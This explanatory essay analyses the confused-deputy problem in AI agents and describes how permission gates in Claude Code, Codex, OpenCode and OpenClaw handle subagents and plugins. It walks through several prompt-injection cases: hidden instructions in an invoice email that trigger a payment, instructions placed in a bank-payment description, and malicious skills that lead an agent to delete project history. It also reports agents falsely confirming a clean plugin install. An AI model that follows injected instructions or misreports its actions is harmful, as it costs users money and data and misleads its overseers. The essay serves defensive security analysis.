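# Who is responsible when an AI agent's plugins and subagents share one permission gate

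## Authority, delegation and the confused deputy

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, sending email or paying bills. The model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions. At that point, many agents have a permission gate, which allows each action, denies it, or requests a person's approval first.

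Several parties can be involved in an action that reaches the permission gate. The user asks for something. The operator is the person or organisation that set up the agent, chose its add-ons and supplied its credentials. The main agent, the model instance that talks with the user, can start subagents, which are separate model instances that each take on part of the task. Third parties write plugins, add-ons that bring an agent new instructions, tools, code or subagents. Computer security calls all such parties principals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any entity whose authority, identity, obligations or accountability matter when an agent uses a tool. It arranges principals in five layers: human users, operators, main agents, subagents, and the services that the tools reach. Plugin authors have no layer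 in that scheme, but their code and instructions can decide what the agent does, so it makes sense to count them as principals too.

Authority is what a principal can cause to happen, directly or through others. Delegating means letting someone else use some of that authority. One way delegation goes wrong is that a system checks one principal's authority when a different principal wanted the action. Security engineers call the program in the middle a confused deputy. It has its own authority, and someone leads it to use that authority for a party with no right to it. The term comes from a 1970s case that did not involve AI.

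### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the engineer Norm Hardy told what he described as a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output.

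To learn which programming language features people used, Tymshare's engineers had the compiler write statistics to a file called STAT in its home directory, SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write files in its own home directory. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler could write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

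Later versions of the story are usually simpler. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), the compiler has permission to write to the billing file because billing is part of its job, a change acknowledged in a footnote. The point about deputies survives, but the simpler version leaves out that nobody at Tymshare decided the compiler should write billing records. The engineers gave the compiler access for the sake of a different file, and the power to write to the billing file was a side effect.

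No one in Hardy's account broke a rule. The system's rules let the customer name any file for the output, and Hardy does not say whether the customer meant harm. The compiler wrote the output to the file the customer named, which its permissions allowed, and the operating system applied the rule it had.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse to write to BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file in SYSX. He concludes that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. To notice this, that person would have had to examine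 every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The general rules for opening files also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

He attributes the problem to the compiler having two authorities, one from the customer who ran it and another from its licence, with no way to tell the operating system which one a given request relied on. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them. The compiler could then try to open BILL on the customer's authority alone, and the request would correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

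Miller and colleagues point out that the underlying problem involves two separate sources, since the customer supplied the file's name and the engineers granted the right to write to it. The name and the right were combined only when the operating system opened the file, and at that point nothing recorded that they had come from different people.

### Access-control lists and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person walking up to it is worthy. A program with ambient authority names only a resource and an operation, and the request succeeds if any of the program's permissions covers it.

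Permissions are usually organised in access-control lists, each of which records who may do what with a particular resource. A list for BILL might let the billing program and the compiler write to it and give customers no access. Every entry could be sensible and the attack would still work, because the compiler makes the request and the system checks the compiler's permissions. The list has no separate entry for the compiler when it is writing a customer's debugging output.

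A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a thing and grants the right to use it. The idea is older than Hardy's story; Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces it to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In a capability system, the engineers would give the compiler a capability to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the file where the output should go.

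| | Access-control list | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer supplies | The name BILL | A reference to a file the customer can already write to |
| Where the right to write comes from | The compiler's entry in the list | The reference itself |
| What the system checks | Whether the compiler may write to BILL | Only that the compiler holds the reference |
| What happens to the billing records | Debugging text overwrites them | Nothing, since the customer has no reference to BILL to hand over |

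(Capabilities have a further use in delegation, since a holder can pass on a narrower right than its own, which is known as attenuation.)

Miller and colleagues note that using capabilities is not enough to prevent the problem. A program that holds many capabilities and tries each one until something works is still a confused deputy, so it has to keep track of what each capability is for. This is much harder for a language model than for a compiler. A compiler's programmer writes one line of code for the statistics and another for the debugging output, and can simply have each line use its own capability.

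### The parts of an agent

A model without tools can only advise. Granados (2026) describes the model listing the steps and a person carrying them out. With tools, the model can act by making a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Surapani and colleagues count both reads and writes as tool calls, so fetching an email and sending money both qualify.

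Many tools reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common format for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this format, for example to search a mailbox or create an invoice. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application that can run many clients, the components that talk to servers. When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the July version of the specification, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The announcement includes a sample tool call that searches for "otters". The call gives the client application's name and version but doesn't identify a subagent, plugin or document that led to the search.

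A plugin may include an MCP server, or it may consist of written instructions that go directly into the model's input. A subagent also receives its task as text, usually from the main agent, and returns text when it finishes.

An agent typically needs an OAuth token to use outside accounts. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without revealing the password. The service issues a token, a long string of characters, which the application attaches to its requests. Tokens can have limits, such as "read mail only". The common kind is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. If a whole agent shares one token, the token works like the compiler's licence, because the surrounding software attaches it to every outgoing request and no part of the agent has to choose it or specify its purpose.

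### One stream of text

Prompt injection is text in a document, message or tool result that a model treats as an instruction. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection because the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes text that the system later reads.

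The attack can be very cheap. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested the assistant of a large European digital bank by sending a customer two cents and putting instructions to the model in the payment's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description, and the instructions could turn the assistant's answer into a phishing message.

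Older software had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the contents of a form field as a command. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because a model predicts what comes next from a single sequence of text, and nothing inside the model marks one stretch as instruction and another as data. Developers can train models to prioritise instructions from the user and operator, or put markers around outside content. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but he doubts that they will ever eliminate the risk, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, but it is the prudent assumption for anyone who gives a model access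 to money.

Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an AI agent. Suppose an agent holds two capabilities, one for the user's errands and one for routine housekeeping. The compiler's programmer could tie each capability to a line of code, but in the agent the model picks which capability to use, and the text of an email can influence that choice.

Blocking everything in an email that resembles an instruction would not work, because a user may tell the agent to "do what Jon asks in his last message". *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to delete a file, which can be either ordinary tidying or sabotage even when the wording is the same. Whether it is tidying or sabotage depends on who issued the instruction and what task the user had authorized.

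An agent that lacks permission to do something can ask an agent with that permission to do it instead. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the second agent will tend to comply, because developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

Some cases have a simple fix outside the model. The security company Quarkslab built a demonstration medical assistant with a tool that fetched any patient's records by number. Its engineers first added a line to the model's standing instructions that limited it to the patient who had logged in. A direct request for someone else's records then failed, but an attack using a hidden comment in a web page still obtained them. The engineers fixed this by changing the tool to take the patient's number from the login session instead of from the model. This works because the correct number depends only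 on who has logged in, which no text can alter.

### Ana's 4,800 euros

An invented case shows where that kind of repair fails. Ana keeps the accounts at a small firm, which operates her AI assistant. The assistant has a mail plugin from one vendor, an invoice plugin from another, and a subagent for payments. All three share one payments token for the firm's bank account. Ana approved payments when she opened the session, and the approval lasts until she closes it. She asks the assistant to pay the invoices due this week.

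1. The mail plugin fetches the recent messages. One comes from a stranger and contains a line in white text on a white background, which says to send an overdue 4,800 euros to a certain account today.
2. The invoice plugin goes through the messages and adds this payment to the list with the genuine ones.
3. The main agent passes the list to the payments subagent.
4. The subagent writes a tool call with the amount and the account number. The permission gate finds that payments have approval in this session, and allows it.
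5. The bank receives a valid token and transfers the money.

Real attackers already write emails much like this one. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an invoice email, reported by the security company Barracuda, with a hidden block that told the summarising AI to add a fake priority task to change a vendor's payment details. An employee would still have had to wire the money, and Barracuda did not say how common such emails were. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign from October 2026 that sent fake invoices for around 88,000 dollars, mostly to financial controllers. The emails also carried an instruction for email agents in one-pixel text, encoded in characters that a human reader cannot see. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* mentions a similar hidden passage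 on a website, which gave AI agents the steps for a complete PayPal transaction.

Ana's case has the same structure as Hardy's, with the account number in place of the name BILL and the token in place of the licence. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the general pattern: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

But Ana's case is harder, because she has the right to pay 4,800 euros. Tymshare's customer had no right to touch BILL, so checking the customer's own authority would have prevented the damage. If the subagent requested the transfer strictly on Ana's authority, the bank would still send it. Quarkslab's repair would not help either, since the right person had logged in. The stranger is the one without any right, and the tool call does not mention the stranger.

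### Permission, cause and answerability

People investigating the lost money will ask whose fault it was, which combines three questions that can have different answers.

One question is who had permission to make payments. The token, the bank's rules and the gate's settings determined this before the email arrived. Both the subagent and Ana had permission.

Another question is who caused the payment. The stranger's line did, in the sense that the payment would not have happened without it. But the payment also depended on the mail plugin passing on text that no human reader could see, the invoice plugin treating a sentence in an email as a debt, and a token that worked for any payee. Siu and colleagues separate this question from permission in their formal framework. They use a graph to record which sources may access which resources, and a separate function to identify the inputs whose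 instructions the agent followed. They treat that function as an ideal because the system does not record the answer, which has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

The last question is who should answer for it, by repaying the money, fixing the software or accepting the blame. Facts about permission and cause are relevant but don't settle this. Hardy asked "Who is to blame?" about the compiler and decided that the code that wrote over the records was not. He knew that granting the licence had made that code wrong, but he did not blame whoever granted it, who could hardly have foreseen the result. The firm that gave Ana's assistant its token is in a similar position, except that it did so after David C and others had published their warnings about models with access to privileged tools.

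## How one gate serves the main agent, its subagents and its plugins

The gate in Ana's assistant allowed the transfer because the session already contained an approval. Her assistant is invented, but real products also store approvals for a whole session. Claude Code is a useful example because its maker, Anthropic, documents the gate step by step. It is a programming agent that runs on a developer's own computer, where it edits files, runs commands and calls tools from MCP servers. The gate is part of the program around the model, so the model can't grant itself permission by writing text. Anthropic notes that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows.

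### One tool call, six steps

Suppose a subagent tries to run a project's tests with `npm test`. Claude Code checks the call in six steps, which Anthropic lists in order as hooks, deny rules, ask rules, permission mode, allow rules and a final callback. A step can decide whether the call runs, send it straight to the callback or pass it to the next step.

Hooks are small programs that Claude Code runs at set moments, including just before a tool call. The user, an administrator or a plugin can supply them. A hook can block the call, force a permission prompt, or approve the call without one. It also receives the fullest description of the requester. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, this includes the tool's name and arguments, identifiers for the session and the user's prompt that the agent is working on, and the current permission mode. If a subagent made the call, the hook also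 receives that subagent's identifier and type. For a subagent from a plugin, the type includes the plugin's name, as in `my-plugin:reviewer`. An operator could therefore write a hook that lets a testing subagent run `npm test` and refuses the same command to every other subagent. Unless someone writes a hook that uses them, the identifiers have no effect here.

Deny rules come next, and a matching one stops the call even if a hook has just approved it. A rule consists of a tool's name and, optionally, a pattern in parentheses. For example, `Bash(git push *)` covers commands that begin with "git push", since Bash is the tool that runs shell commands. A rule can't specify who is making the call, so it applies to the main agent and every subagent. Rules can mention a subagent only to control whether it runs. A deny rule for `Agent(Explore)` prevents the agent from starting the subagent called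 Explore, but doesn't affect what Explore may do once it is running.

A rule can single out a plugin's tools because the name of each tool from a plugin's MCP server includes the plugin's name. This identifies the supplier of the tool, which may not be the party that wanted it used. If a plugin's written instructions lead the main agent to run an ordinary shell command, the call has the same form as any other shell command from the main agent, so the gate has no plugin name to match.

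Ask rules use the same format and send matching calls to a person for confirmation, even in the mode that skips most prompts. An MCP server can also mark one of its tools as requiring user interaction, and calls to that tool then go to a person even when an allow rule matches.

The permission mode is a general setting for how much Claude Code approves by itself. In the default mode, the call goes on to the allow rules. `acceptEdits` approves file edits within the working directory, while `plan` lets the agent explore a project and propose changes but holds its edits for review. In `auto`, a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the person. `dontAsk` denies any call that would otherwise prompt the person, and `bypassPermissions` approves nearly every call that reaches this step. The mode applies to every caller, although a subagent can sometimes run in a different mode from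 the main agent.

If an allow rule matches, the call runs. Claude Code also approves some harmless calls at this step without a rule, such as reading a file in the working directory. Allow rules have the same gap as deny rules, so a rule allowing `npm test` applies no matter who requests the command.

Any tool call still undecided goes to a person. The ordinary terminal program shows a prompt on the screen. Developers who build their own application on Anthropic's software kit instead supply a callback, a function that Claude Code calls to get a decision. According to Anthropic, the callback receives the tool's name, its input and some further context, including the subagent's identifier if a subagent made the call.

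The requester's identity is therefore available at the beginning and end of the process, but not to the rules in between. The callback runs only when nothing earlier has settled the call. A developer might write a callback that checks which subagent is calling, then add an allow rule for convenience, which stops the check from running for that tool. Anthropic's documentation warns about this, and the software kit prints a warning for some of the configurations that cause it. A hook is the recommended place for a check that must run on every call.

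*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends a slightly different order. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) is a design guide for the software around a model, and would settle deny rules before any hook, mode or approval, though its own test system does not yet manage this. Claude Code runs hooks first but reaches much the same result, because a hook's approval doesn't cancel a deny rule. There is an exception for plugins that contain a "mod", which is JavaScript that runs inside Claude Code itself and can return its own decision after the hooks have run. Where an organisation manages the settings or the login, deny rules hold against a mod by default. On other installations a mod's approval can override them. (Some plugin code never meets the gate at all.)

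A plugin can have two roles at this gate. Its instructions or subagents can lead to a request, and its hooks or mods can help decide requests, including those from other plugins' subagents. Plugin hooks run inside every subagent as well as in the main conversation.

### How an answer becomes a rule

When Claude Code asks for permission to run `npm test`, the user can answer yes, yes with "don't ask again for: npm test *", or no. Some prompts also offer to switch to auto mode. The "don't ask again" option creates an allow rule. For shell commands, Claude Code saves the rule in a settings file at the root of the project's repository and applies it to later sessions anywhere in that repository. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

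Anthropic has taken some care over which actions a lasting approval covers. If the user approves two commands joined together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, so that permission for one doesn't depend on the other. It offers lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. The prompt shows the user which commands the rule will cover, but not which subagents and plugins will be able to use it.

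Rules can also come from an organisation, the user's own settings, or files inside a project. A project file may have been written by a stranger who published the repository, so Claude Code ignores its allow rules until the user says they trust the folder. It applies the project's deny rules immediately because they can only restrict. The gate can therefore identify which file a rule came from, but Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Answering Is Administering* that a saved rule doesn't record who wrote it, and that what a gate records limits which decisions it can safely leave to others.

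### What a subagent inherits

A subagent in Claude Code starts a fresh conversation with a task description that the main agent writes. It doesn't see what the user and the main agent have said to each other. But Anthropic states that the built-in subagents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, and deny rules in the settings also apply to user-defined subagents.

Someone who defines a subagent can limit its tool exposure by listing the tools it may or may not use, but this control is fairly coarse. If the list of forbidden tools contains `Bash(git push *)`, Claude Code removes the whole shell tool from the subagent instead of blocking only pushes. To block only pushes, the user has to write an ordinary deny rule, which also applies to the main agent. A subagent's definition can also include hooks that run only while it is active, and these can set finer limits. Anthropic's example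 is a subagent that may query a database but not change it.

The definition can also specify a permission mode, but the main conversation's mode often overrides it:

- If the main conversation is in `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions`, the subagent runs in that mode too, whatever its definition specifies.
- If the main conversation is in `plan`, the subagent stays in `plan`.
- If the main conversation is in the default mode or `dontAsk`, the subagent gets the mode in its definition, except that Claude Code never applies `bypassPermissions` this way, and applies `auto` only where it is available.

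In `plan` mode, the override prevents the main agent from avoiding review of its plan by giving the edits to a subagent. The override is harder to defend in the permissive modes. If a user has written a subagent that prompts for every edit, switching the main conversation to `acceptEdits` removes those prompts. Anthropic warns that subagents may have different instructions and "less constrained behavior" than the main agent, and that inheriting `bypassPermissions` gives them full access to the system.

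Subagents normally run in the background while the user does other things. By default, Claude Code won't let the agent start another subagent while 20 are already running, and subagents can nest three layers deep. When a subagent needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session with the subagent's name. The user can refuse that call and let the subagent continue working. But if the user picks an answer that lasts beyond the one call, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation and the other subagents.

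This arrangement seems fairly recent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents, and the copy of Claude Code it examined automatically denied background subagents' requests for permission. That was safer in one respect, since no one could approve a request, but a subagent that needed permission halfway through a task could not get it.

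Claude Code stops agents from approving things for each other. A message from one agent doesn't count as the user's approval of a pending prompt and can't change a subagent's permission settings. When a subagent finishes, the main agent receives its report under a header stating that any instructions or approvals in the report carry no authority from the user. In `auto` mode, the classifier also reviews the subagent's work before the main agent gets the report.

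If a subagent's report leads the main agent to make a tool call, the gate checks the call as usual, but with the main agent as the requester. The subagent's identifier is attached only to the subagent's own calls, not to calls the main agent makes because of the report.

### Subagents from plugins

Claude Code is stricter with subagents that come from plugins, and ignores any hooks, MCP servers or permission mode set in their definitions. Anthropic gives only "security reasons" for this, but the logic is fairly clear. A plugin author who could set the permission mode could choose how much supervision their own subagent gets. The author can still put hooks and MCP servers in the plugin itself, where they apply whenever the plugin is enabled and aren't confined to the subagent.

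The restriction also rules out some useful settings. An author can't ship a subagent with a stricter permission mode than usual, or with a hook that checks only that subagent's calls, because Claude Code discards these settings along with the dangerous ones. The author can still limit which tools the subagent has.

If a plugin's subagent often needs to run a command and the user is tired of the prompts, Anthropic suggests two solutions. The user can copy the subagent's file into their own folder, where Claude Code treats it as the user's own and accepts all its settings. Or the user can add an allow rule to the settings, but the documentation warns that the rule will apply to the entire session, not only to the plugin's subagent. The rule format described above has no way to limit a command rule to one plugin, so a user who gives a plugin permission this way also gives it to the main agent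 and the other plugins.

Copying the file avoids this, but the user's copy won't change when the author corrects the original. The user also takes over responsibility for settings they may not have read.

### How Ana's approval spread

Ana's session started with an approval for payments, which might have happened this way if her assistant's gate worked like Claude Code's. The payments subagent asks to pay the firm's 60-euro phone bill, and the prompt shows the subagent's name, the phone company's account and the amount. Ana checks the details against the bill and finds them correct. She has a dozen more bills to pay, so she chooses the approval that lasts for the rest of the session.

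She has seen one subagent make one sensible request. The gate now has an allow rule that names the payment tool but not the subagent, even though the subagent's name was in the prompt. The rule also leaves out the phone company, because an allow rule for an MCP tool in Claude Code covers the tool with any arguments. Limits on payees or amounts need a separate check.

When the call for 4,800 euros arrives later, no hook examines it and no deny or ask rule matches. The default mode passes it on, the allow rule matches, and the payment goes through. The gate would have allowed the call whether it came from the main agent, a subagent belonging to the invoice plugin, or a subagent that didn't exist when Ana answered the prompt. Her approval of the phone bill has become ambient authority, which all of these programs can use without indicating that they are relying on it, even though most of them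 have no connection with the phone bill.

Storing the subagent's name in the rule would help if the invoice plugin's subagent tried to pay the stranger directly. The gate would find no rule for that subagent and show Ana a new prompt with an unexpected name on it. She might well wonder why an invoice reader was trying to send money.

But it would not have helped in the actual case. The main agent gave the payments subagent a list containing the false invoice, and the payments subagent made the call, so a rule reserved for that subagent would still have matched. Hardy's compiler had the same problem. It was the right program to write files in its directory, but it was writing them for the wrong person. Grants tied to a requester reduce the number of programs that can misuse an approval, but they don't stop an approved program from misusing it on someone else's instructions.

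The firm could instead have set an ask rule for the payment tool, or chosen a payment tool whose maker had marked it as requiring user interaction. Ana would then have seen the 4,800 euros and the account number before the transfer. But the prompt would still have named the payments subagent, which she trusts, and would not have mentioned the email. She would have had to catch the mistake from the payee and the amount, among a dozen similar prompts.

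### The case for sharing

Those dozen prompts are the main reason gates share approvals. Michael and Roesner studied 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises their study as finding that the commercial products often leave people to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions by a language model, with little transparency or control. Separate approvals for each subagent would add to the burden. If five subagents each needed to run the project's tests, the user would answer the same question five times, and would probably stop reading it after the second.

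A shared gate also gives an organisation one place to set policy. In Claude Code, administrators can deploy managed settings, which users and projects mostly can't override, and can make Claude Code ignore permission rules from any other settings. If a company forbids a command, the ban also covers subagents added later. If each subagent had its own policy, someone could leave a rule out of a new one, and the main agent could look for a subagent with looser rules and give it the job.

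Another, more technical reason is that a subagent's name doesn't reliably identify it. Claude Code takes the name from a field in the subagent's file, and if two files in different places use the same name, it loads the one from the location with higher priority. If approvals were saved by name, an approval for "payments" could pass to a different set of instructions because someone added a file. A product that tied approvals to subagents would need a more reliable identifier and a rule for what happens to an approval when the file changes.

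These are good reasons, but they support shared denials much better than shared approvals. An allow rule that covers too many subagents gives them authority the user never thought about while everything appears to work, whereas an overly broad deny rule causes some inconvenience and is noticed when someone's work stops. Claude Code already makes a similar distinction for project files, applying their deny rules at once but their allow rules only after the user grants trust. A gate could treat subagents similarly, with shared deny rules and separate approvals. This would mean more prompts, which might be acceptable for payments but intolerable for running tests.

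### Other products

The basic design is widespread. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes a kit for building agents in which rules and an explicit permission mode can settle some requests, and the rest go to a callback with the same name as Anthropic's. Those requests fail if the developer hasn't supplied a callback. Letta, which also makes an agent platform, lets developers set a permission mode when they create an agent or for each session.

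Products differ in how much information they pass to the hook. VS Code's *Legacy Local hooks reference*, which covers an older agent in Microsoft's code editor, lists the common fields that hooks receive as the time, working directory, session, event and transcript location. These fields distinguish sessions but not subagents, so an operator who wanted different rules for different subagents would have to identify them from other information.

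OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, uses policy rules written as short pieces of code. Barbaste and colleagues reproduce one that allows `git status`. It contains a command pattern, a decision and a few test examples, but does not identify the requester. Codex has also adopted hooks with nearly the same names as Claude Code's. A second model can review actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, and Codex refuses the action if that model takes too long or returns a malformed answer. A subagent inherits its parent's policy and its sandbox, the operating system's restrictions on file and network access.

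In Google's Gemini CLI, users can approve a call once, always approve it, or reject it, and broader modes approve edits or everything. Each run of a subagent gets its own set of tools, which could be quite limited, but the built-in general-purpose subagent has access to all registered tools.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested permission inheritance in practice by running Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in several permission modes and checking whether a subagent could write files outside the project's folder. In all 45 runs, the subagent could do so exactly when its parent could, so starting a subagent didn't reduce authority. The test covers only one type of action, and restricting a subagent's tools could give a different result, but it is good evidence of what happens when users don't set such restrictions.

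Of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, nine can use subagents, at least through an extension, and some of those give a subagent less authority than its parent has. Hermes, from Nous Research, gives a subagent only tools that its parent also has, and withholds six of those. Mistral Vibe shares the parent's stored permissions with the subagent, but at the time of the study its only subagent profile was for exploring code, so a shared approval could unlock less.

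OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, comes closest to the split between denials and approvals. Its rules can be specific to an agent or a session, and a child session inherits its parent's deny rules. Still, *AuthorityLens* (2026) found that a child keeps much of its parent's practical authority. In the configuration it audited, a child of the standard "build" agent lost the ability to start further subagents but could still edit ordinary files. OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default, so inheriting only the denials doesn't restrict a child much when there are few of them.

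OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people reach through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Its central program, the gateway, is more than a permission gate because it connects the messages, agents and tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. Each conversation has a session key, but the key only determines where messages go and is not evidence of permission. By default, any unsandboxed agent with tools can read and message the sessions of every other agent on the gateway.

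In OpenClaw's standard setup for a single trusted operator, commands on the host computer run without approval prompts, which the documentation calls intentional. Operators can turn on approvals, and each approval then applies to the exact request. The documentation describes approvals as guardrails for what the operator intends, not as a way to keep hostile users apart. To separate hostile users, it recommends separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts. This is cruder than a rule for each requester, but the separation doesn't depend on the gate identifying who is behind a request.

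The weakness is that the agent can receive text from people who aren't allowed to start it. OpenClaw distinguishes between who may start the agent and whose text the agent may see. An operator can restrict the first to a list of approved senders, but by default OpenClaw still passes on quoted messages and thread history from people who are not on the list. The stranger who wrote to Ana would not need to be an approved user for the message to reach her assistant. OpenClaw offers a setting to filter such text and advises loading only plugins that the operator explicitly trusts. Neither would help with an email sent to the firm, because Ana's assistant has to read the firm's email to do its job.

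The following table compares four of these gates.

| Product | What the gate records about the requester | How far a grant extends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Hooks, callbacks and background prompts identify the subagent; saved rules don't | The whole session or, for a saved command, later sessions in the same repository |
| Codex CLI | Policy rules contain a command pattern and no requester | To subagents, which inherit the parent's policy and sandbox |
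| OpenCode | Rules can be specific to an agent or session | A child keeps much of its parent's authority but by default can't start further subagents |
| OpenClaw | The gateway authenticates callers; the session key only routes messages | Everyone who can message the agent shares its tool authority |

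## What a plugin can do with its host's authority

A permission gate checks tool calls, but a plugin can also act without making one. Many plugins contain programs that run on the user's computer once someone installs or enables the plugin. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you".

A plugin can use its host's authority through its code or its text. The code acts directly, with the rights of the user's account or of the application that loaded it. The text enters the model's context, which is all the text the model works from, and changes how the model uses the tools it already has. The two routes leave different evidence of who was behind an action.

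Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, studied 8,351 plugins from 2,018 Claude Code marketplaces, which are catalogues that list plugins and where to fetch them. They separate components that shape the model's responses, such as skills (instruction files the model loads when they seem relevant), from components that operate independently of the conversation, such as hooks. About a third of the plugins (34.4%) combine several types of component. Hereiz and colleagues count MCP servers among the independent components, but a server belongs in both groups because its tool descriptions and results also reach the model.

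| Component | How it acts | What passes through the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Runs a command at set moments, such as after every edit | Nothing the hook does itself |
| Background program | Runs alongside the session | Nothing |
| In-process module | Runs inside the host application | Nothing the module does directly |
| MCP server | Runs as a program and supplies text to the model | Calls to its tools, but not what the program does when it receives them |
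| Skill or command | Adds instructions to the context | The model's later tool calls, with the model as requester |
| Subagent | Starts a model instance with the plugin author's instructions | The subagent's tool calls |

### Code that runs outside the gate

Suppose the vendor of Ana's invoice plugin adds a background program in an update. It starts with her next session, and if it can read the file that holds the firm's payments token, it can contact the bank directly. A deny rule against payments would stop her agent from paying anyone but wouldn't affect this program.

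According to Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a plugin can start background processes, add programs to the shell's search path, and replace the main session's standing instructions when the user enables it. The search path is the list of folders where the shell looks for a program by name. The permission gate's allow rule for `npm test` matches the words of the command, so a plugin that changes the search path may change which program the rule lets run.

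In OpenClaw, plugins run in the same process as the gateway. According to the plugin documentation in openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, a plugin can register background services and automatic replies, and the automatic replies run without the AI agent. Someone could therefore message such an assistant and trigger an action without involving a language model.

The gate records none of this, so investigators trying to attribute an action have to turn to the operating system or the outside service. The operating system's logs may show which hook acted if it ran as a separate program, but if the code ran inside OpenClaw's gateway, they can show only that the gateway did something.

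If investigators still have the exact files that ran, they can usually work out what the program did by reading the code, without having to guess how a model interpreted it.

The author of a plugin's code can be hard to identify. Anthropic provides a validation command that rejects plugin names imitating its own, but Claude Code still installs and loads plugins with such names. A marketplace's owner can also add skills and subagents to someone else's plugin through its catalogue entry, and can replace the plugin's hooks for a given event. A harmful hook may therefore have come from the marketplace rather than the plugin's author.

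### Text that works through the model

A skill's text has no effect until a model reads it, but that happens more often than users might expect. On every turn, Claude Code's context includes the name and description of every skill the model can choose by itself, even if the user never uses the plugin. The full text loads when the model or the user picks the skill.

In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm such text can do by writing 26 malicious skills for OpenClaw. The skills added guidance to the context before the user's first request. This guidance described harmful actions as ordinary good practice rather than ordering them. For example, it presented a project's version history as clutter that developers commonly delete. When a user later asked the agent to free up disk space, the agent deleted the history of active projects.

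The attacks succeeded between 16.0% and 64.2% of the time across six models and 52 everyday requests, and the agent usually didn't ask the user to confirm. The paper's introduction gives a higher maximum, 89%, for 78 requests. Liu and colleagues assumed that nothing strictly isolated the agent's actions, so the attacks should succeed less often against a well-sandboxed agent.

Here the gate does have a record, but it implicates the wrong party. It shows the main agent deleting files just after the user asked for more disk space, so anyone reading it would probably blame the model's judgement, or the user for asking so vaguely.

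*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the problem to how OpenClaw assembles the model's input. OpenClaw adds the text of skills to that input without distinguishing the operator's instructions from a stranger's. The gate then receives an ordinary tool call from the model. Keeping a copy of the skill's text would help an investigator, but they would still have to infer which passage the model had followed.

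Text can also lead an agent to enable new code. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) reports that the guard on OpenClaw's agent configuration tool didn't cover some settings that only the operator should control, including which plugins are on and which MCP servers the agent uses. If an agent had access to that tool, a prompt injection could make it change those settings permanently. Code enabled this way would run outside the gate, long after the email or web page containing the injection had left the conversation.

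### Plugin4Shell

Careful organisations deal with the code route by reviewing a plugin before they allow it. They then rely on version pinning, in which the marketplace records the identifier of the reviewed version and the agent should install only that version.

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code without the user clicking on anything. The agent would then report a clean installation of the approved version (Constantin, 2026).

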